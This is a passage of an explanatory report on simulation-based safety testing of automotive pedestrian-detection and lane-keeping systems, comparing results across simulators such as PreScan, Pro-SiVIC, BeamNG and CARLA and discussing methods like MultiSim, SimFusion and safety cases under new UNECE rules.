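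In the follow-up, Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the full record of two runs of the same scenario, step by step. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause lies in how CARLA sets up a scenario. The average similarity fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. Small differences can produce such a low figure because the measure multiplies the similarities of all steps. With about 480 observations and actions in 12 seconds, a similarity of 99.5% at each one gives a total of about 10%. Despite the divergence, 124 of the 220 scenarios had the same outcome in all ten runs.

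The closest comparison for failures found by a search is *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They reran 658 collisions that eight automatic test generators had found for Apollo, an open-source driving system, nine times each in the same simulator. Each round of reruns reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) recurred every time. So 9% to 14% of these failures disappeared in a single rerun with no change of simulator, compared with the 31% of critical scenarios that disappeared between PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

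PeVi's tests were probably less flaky than Apollo's. Apollo steers the car, so a slightly different reading can lead to a different manoeuvre, which changes the next reading. PeVi has no such feedback because the car and pedestrian follow their inputs. The road was also empty, as in the BeamNG set-up with 1% flaky tests. The distances, at least, should therefore have varied little between runs, and most of the 221 collisions that became misses probably reflect real differences between the two set-ups.

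PeVi's detections, however, may vary between runs. Huai and colleagues found that Apollo's planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but messages between modules arrive at unpredictable times, so the input varies. Pro-SiVIC sends its data to PeVi over the same kind of link. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, likewise list communication delays among the reasons a simulated robot behaves differently from run to run. Amini and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making the simulator wait for the driving system at each step, which the Pro-SiVIC set-up did not do.

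The separate computers may also matter. Simulink lost messages because it was too slow, so a faster or slower machine could have changed what PeVi received.

Reruns within each simulator would have given the 2021 study a baseline for how much results vary without a change of simulator. Pro-SiVIC reproduced 69% of PreScan's critical scenarios. If PreScan had reproduced 95% of them on a rerun, the change of simulator would account for 26 of the 31 percentage points lost. If it had reproduced only 70%, the change would account for one point. The reruns would also have shown whether the 83 flipped detections were already unstable in PreScan.

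Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment. At the 2 minutes per simulation measured in 2016, that would take ten hours in PreScan. For Pro-SiVIC, the researchers had their 20 repeats, but the paper does not report how much the results differed.

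## What can simulated tests prove about the safety of machine learning in cars?

A simulated test can expose a weakness, which engineers can then confirm or rule out by other means. A passed test proves much less, because the result applies to the road only if the simulator is accurate in that situation. Based on their results, Borg and colleagues recommend that testers use more than one simulator and guide the search with measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal workings. Both recommendations are sensible, but testers who apply them too literally can miss the failures that matter most.

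### Using more than one simulator

Each simulator reflects its maker's expertise and priorities, and one tool will rarely model everything well. Borg and colleagues therefore suggest repeating tests in simulators with different strengths and relying mainly on results that hold in several. They argue that if a system's performance does not carry over to a second simulator, it would be "overly optimistic" to expect it to carry over to the real world.

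This argument works well for passed tests. In 38 of the reruns, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed the same one in Pro-SiVIC. The two simulators are presumably more like each other than either is like a real street, so nobody should count on PeVi detecting that pedestrian on the road.

Requiring both simulators to agree works badly for failed tests. In 45 reruns, PeVi missed the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC, although the situation was dangerous in both. An engineer who kept only shared failures would drop 151 of PreScan's 229 safety violations, including these 45, and some of them may be real.

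To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that 100 of 1,000 scenarios would end in failure on a real road. Each of two simulators reproduces 80% of these failures but reports a failure in 10% of the 900 harmless scenarios, and their errors are independent.

| Engineers investigate a scenario if it fails in | Real failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one particular simulator | 80 | 90 |
| both simulators | 64 | 9 |
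| at least one of the two | 96 | 171 |

Requiring both simulators to agree on a failure removes most of the false alarms, which helps a team with little time for debugging. But it finds 16 fewer real failures than a single simulator would. In a safety argument, a missed failure usually matters more than a false alarm, so it makes more sense to investigate every scenario that fails in either simulator.

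The low number of false alarms also depends on the simulators making different mistakes. If half of each simulator's false alarms came from an error that both share, the two would agree on about 47 false alarms instead of 9. It is even more dangerous for both simulators to leave out the same thing, because they then agree on a pass. For example, neither of PeVi's bare virtual streets could have revealed a failure that depends on rain or a parked car.

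### What happened when researchers combined simulators

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) developed a test method based on agreement between simulators. They use "digital twin" more narrowly, to mean a replica of one specific vehicle. Few companies can afford such a replica, so the researchers tried to approximate it using two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings.

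They tested neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using BeamNG and a simulator from the education company Udacity. An automatic search generated 10,260 test roads, which the researchers grouped by the number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest one. They ran the roads in both simulators and multiplied the two failure rates for each group:

p = p₁ × p₂.

In one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product of the two failure rates was zero. The car did not fail on these roads in the digital twin either. Multiplying also lowers the estimate when the simulators agree, since two failure rates of 50% give 25%. The product is therefore more useful for ranking types of road than as a literal probability.

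The researchers compared the simulators' predictions with the failures of a digital twin of a 1:16-scale electric car. They used three networks, each trained in two versions, and in four of these six cases the pair of simulators predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone.

The result was more mixed when they replaced the failure rates with how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. The pair then predicted failures at least as well as the better simulator in five of the six cases. But in all six, the pair's results correlated less closely with the twin's failure rates than the better simulator's did, though more closely than the worse simulator's. The pair may therefore mainly help a team that doesn't know which of its simulators to trust.

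MultiSim, the method described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, combines the simulators earlier, while the search is still running. It runs each candidate road in two simulators and compares roads on four numbers:

F(x) = (f₁, f₂, f_d, f_a).

Here f₁ and f₂ measure how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each simulator, f_d is the difference between these two values, and f_a measures how much the road differs from those already tried. The search favours roads that are unlike earlier ones and produce large deviations with little difference between the simulators. For example, the difference is 0.1 m if the car strays by 2.5 m in one simulator and 2.4 m in the other, but 2.5 m if it strays by 3.0 m and 0.5 m. A deviation above 2.2 m counts as a failure, and MultiSim reports a road only if the car fails in both simulators.

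To check the results, the researchers reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used. They called a failure valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

The gap between MultiSim's 70% and single-simulator search's 47% overstates the benefit of the search. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more simulators, while a MultiSim failure had to recur in only one more because it had already occurred in two. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% would pass both checks, close to the observed 47%. Much of MultiSim's advantage may come from having already checked its failures in a second simulator. MultiSim and digital siblings faced the same check, and their rates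 differed by five percentage points.

The average also combines very different results. With BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator made for small self-driving cars, 99% of the failures were valid for one of the three lane-keeping networks but only about a quarter for another. How well a pair of simulators works can therefore depend on the system being tested.

The MultiSim researchers assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect, but the simulators have a lot in common. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, and all three show the same asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. MultiSim treats Donkey as one of three equal simulators, whereas Biagiola and colleagues used it as their digital twin and therefore as their standard of truth, and neither study tested a physical car.

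In SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues paired a low-compute simulator with a detailed one. They first ran a set of scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's inputs whether the verdict would be the same in both. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scenario only in the low-compute simulator. Otherwise it uses the detailed one, whereas MultiSim would discard a scenario on which the simulators were likely to disagree.

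Across three traffic situations, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, while running 31% fewer detailed simulations. In the situation most like PeVi's tests, with a pedestrian crossing a straight road, SimFusion found an average of 247 failures per search, compared with 76 for the search that used only the detailed simulator.

In the same study, the two simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because the car passed in both. At most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the less detailed one, so engineers who kept only shared failures would have discarded roughly three-quarters of the detailed simulator's failures, or more. The paper's text and its percentages conflict on which kind of disagreement was more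 common, but these limits hold either way.

SimFusion does not avoid this problem completely. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that passed in the less detailed simulator in the more detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian tests and 16% in a motorway scenario. They also treated the more detailed simulator's results as correct, so their study cannot show how many of these failures would happen on a road.

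### Measures that leave out perception

In SimFusion's pedestrian tests, the simpler simulator gives the driving system the pedestrian's exact position. The system therefore cannot overlook the pedestrian, which may be one reason why tests in this simulator miss so many failures.

The recommendation to avoid measures that depend on a simulator's internals carries a similar risk. Borg and colleagues expect more consistent results for PeVi without FF3, the measure that depends on the sensors.

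They are probably right, but part of the improvement would come from measuring less. An engineer could calculate FF1 from the five inputs without a simulator, and could also calculate FF2 if they knew the size of the warning area. PeVi's engineers need a simulator mainly to find out what the sensor and camera would report, and dropping FF3 removes information about that.

Leaving out perception matters even more for a learned detector, because whether a neural network recognizes a person can depend on clothing, light and background, none of which affects FF1 or FF2. A search guided by these two measures can find a detection missed for one of those reasons only by accident.

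In an extreme case, Ebadi, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator called SVL. Their search for test cases could change the weather, the time of day, and the colours and movements of road users. But SVL sent Apollo ground-truth data, the correct positions of everything around the car, instead of sensor readings to interpret, so darkness or an unusual colour could not make Apollo overlook anyone in these tests.

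The search caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. These collisions may reveal faults in how Apollo plans and brakes, or they may have been unavoidable. They don't show how well its neural networks detect pedestrians.

Testers could instead keep a measure of perception, such as the distance at which the system first detects the pedestrian, and report it separately from the other distances. Such a measure would probably vary more between simulators than FF1 does, but for a learned detector that variation is useful because it helps engineers find the scenarios in which the test result depends on how a simulator draws a person.

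### From PeVi to neural networks

Borg and colleagues were mainly interested in perception systems that use deep neural networks, but they left recommendations for testing machine learning to later work. They do not describe PeVi as a neural network, so applying their findings to learned systems is an inference.

Later work makes the inference plausible, suggesting that a network can depend heavily on the simulator that supplied its training images. TCP, one of the three networks in the MultiSim study, included an image-processing part trained in the CARLA simulator. The pre-trained system failed consistently in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, so the researchers retrained it on data from all three.

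The researchers moved PeVi to Pro-SiVIC unchanged, so they did not face the problem that retraining creates. If engineers test a network exactly as it will run in the car, it may fail just because the simulator's images are artificial, but if they retrain it for the simulator, they are no longer testing the network that will run in the car.

Biagiola and colleagues tried to get around this by using additional neural networks to translate each simulator's images into ones that resemble pictures from a real car's camera. They then trained one version of each lane-keeping network on the translated images. In the digital twin, these versions completed 95% of a set of test roads on average, while those trained on ordinary simulator images completed 69%.

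However, the siblings' failure rates correlated less strongly with the twin's when the networks used translated images (0.42 to 0.46) than when they used ordinary simulator images (0.57 to 0.71). Part of the drop may come from the better driving, since rarer failures are harder to predict. The translation could also add or remove a detail that affects the network's decision. More realistic images therefore don't guarantee that simulated tests predict failures more accurately.

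### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Results from a search like the one run on PeVi can support a safety case by showing where the system is weak, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

To estimate a failure rate, engineers need scenarios drawn at random from the traffic that the system will meet. Suppose they run *n* independent scenarios and see no failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate *p* is then no higher than the value that solves

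(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/*n*. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 encounters, they would need about 30,000 simulations without a failure. At 2 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours on one computer, which is quite feasible. But the result limits the failure rate only in the simulator. Ten times as many simulations would give a limit ten times lower without making the virtual pedestrians any more realistic.

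Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) later presented a safety case, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, for the machine learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians. Unlike PeVi, SMIRK brakes by itself, so a false detection can be dangerous as well as a missed one. The safety case covers only the learned component, so it does not claim that a whole car is safe.

Safety cases are now also part of international vehicle regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk and must continue to monitor it in service. The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, applies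 to systems that drive the car themselves, so it would not cover a warning system like PeVi.

The regulation allows simulated evidence, but according to UN News (2026), manufacturers must make sure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a draft guidance document that covers frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility but adds no new obligations.

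Requiring credible simulation does not by itself require a second simulator. A manufacturer could make a stronger case by comparing its simulator with measurements from real vehicles than by comparing it with another simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a related proposal for a global technical regulation that would require virtual tests, track tests and tests in real traffic. Track tests can reveal an error that every simulator shares, which comparing simulators cannot do.

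A second simulator would still help manufacturers decide what to test on the track, where every run is slow and expensive. Scenarios in which two simulators give different results are good candidates. For PeVi, these would include the 45 dangerous scenarios in which it missed the pedestrian only in PreScan. Engineers could stage some of them with a real car and a dummy to find out which simulator was right.
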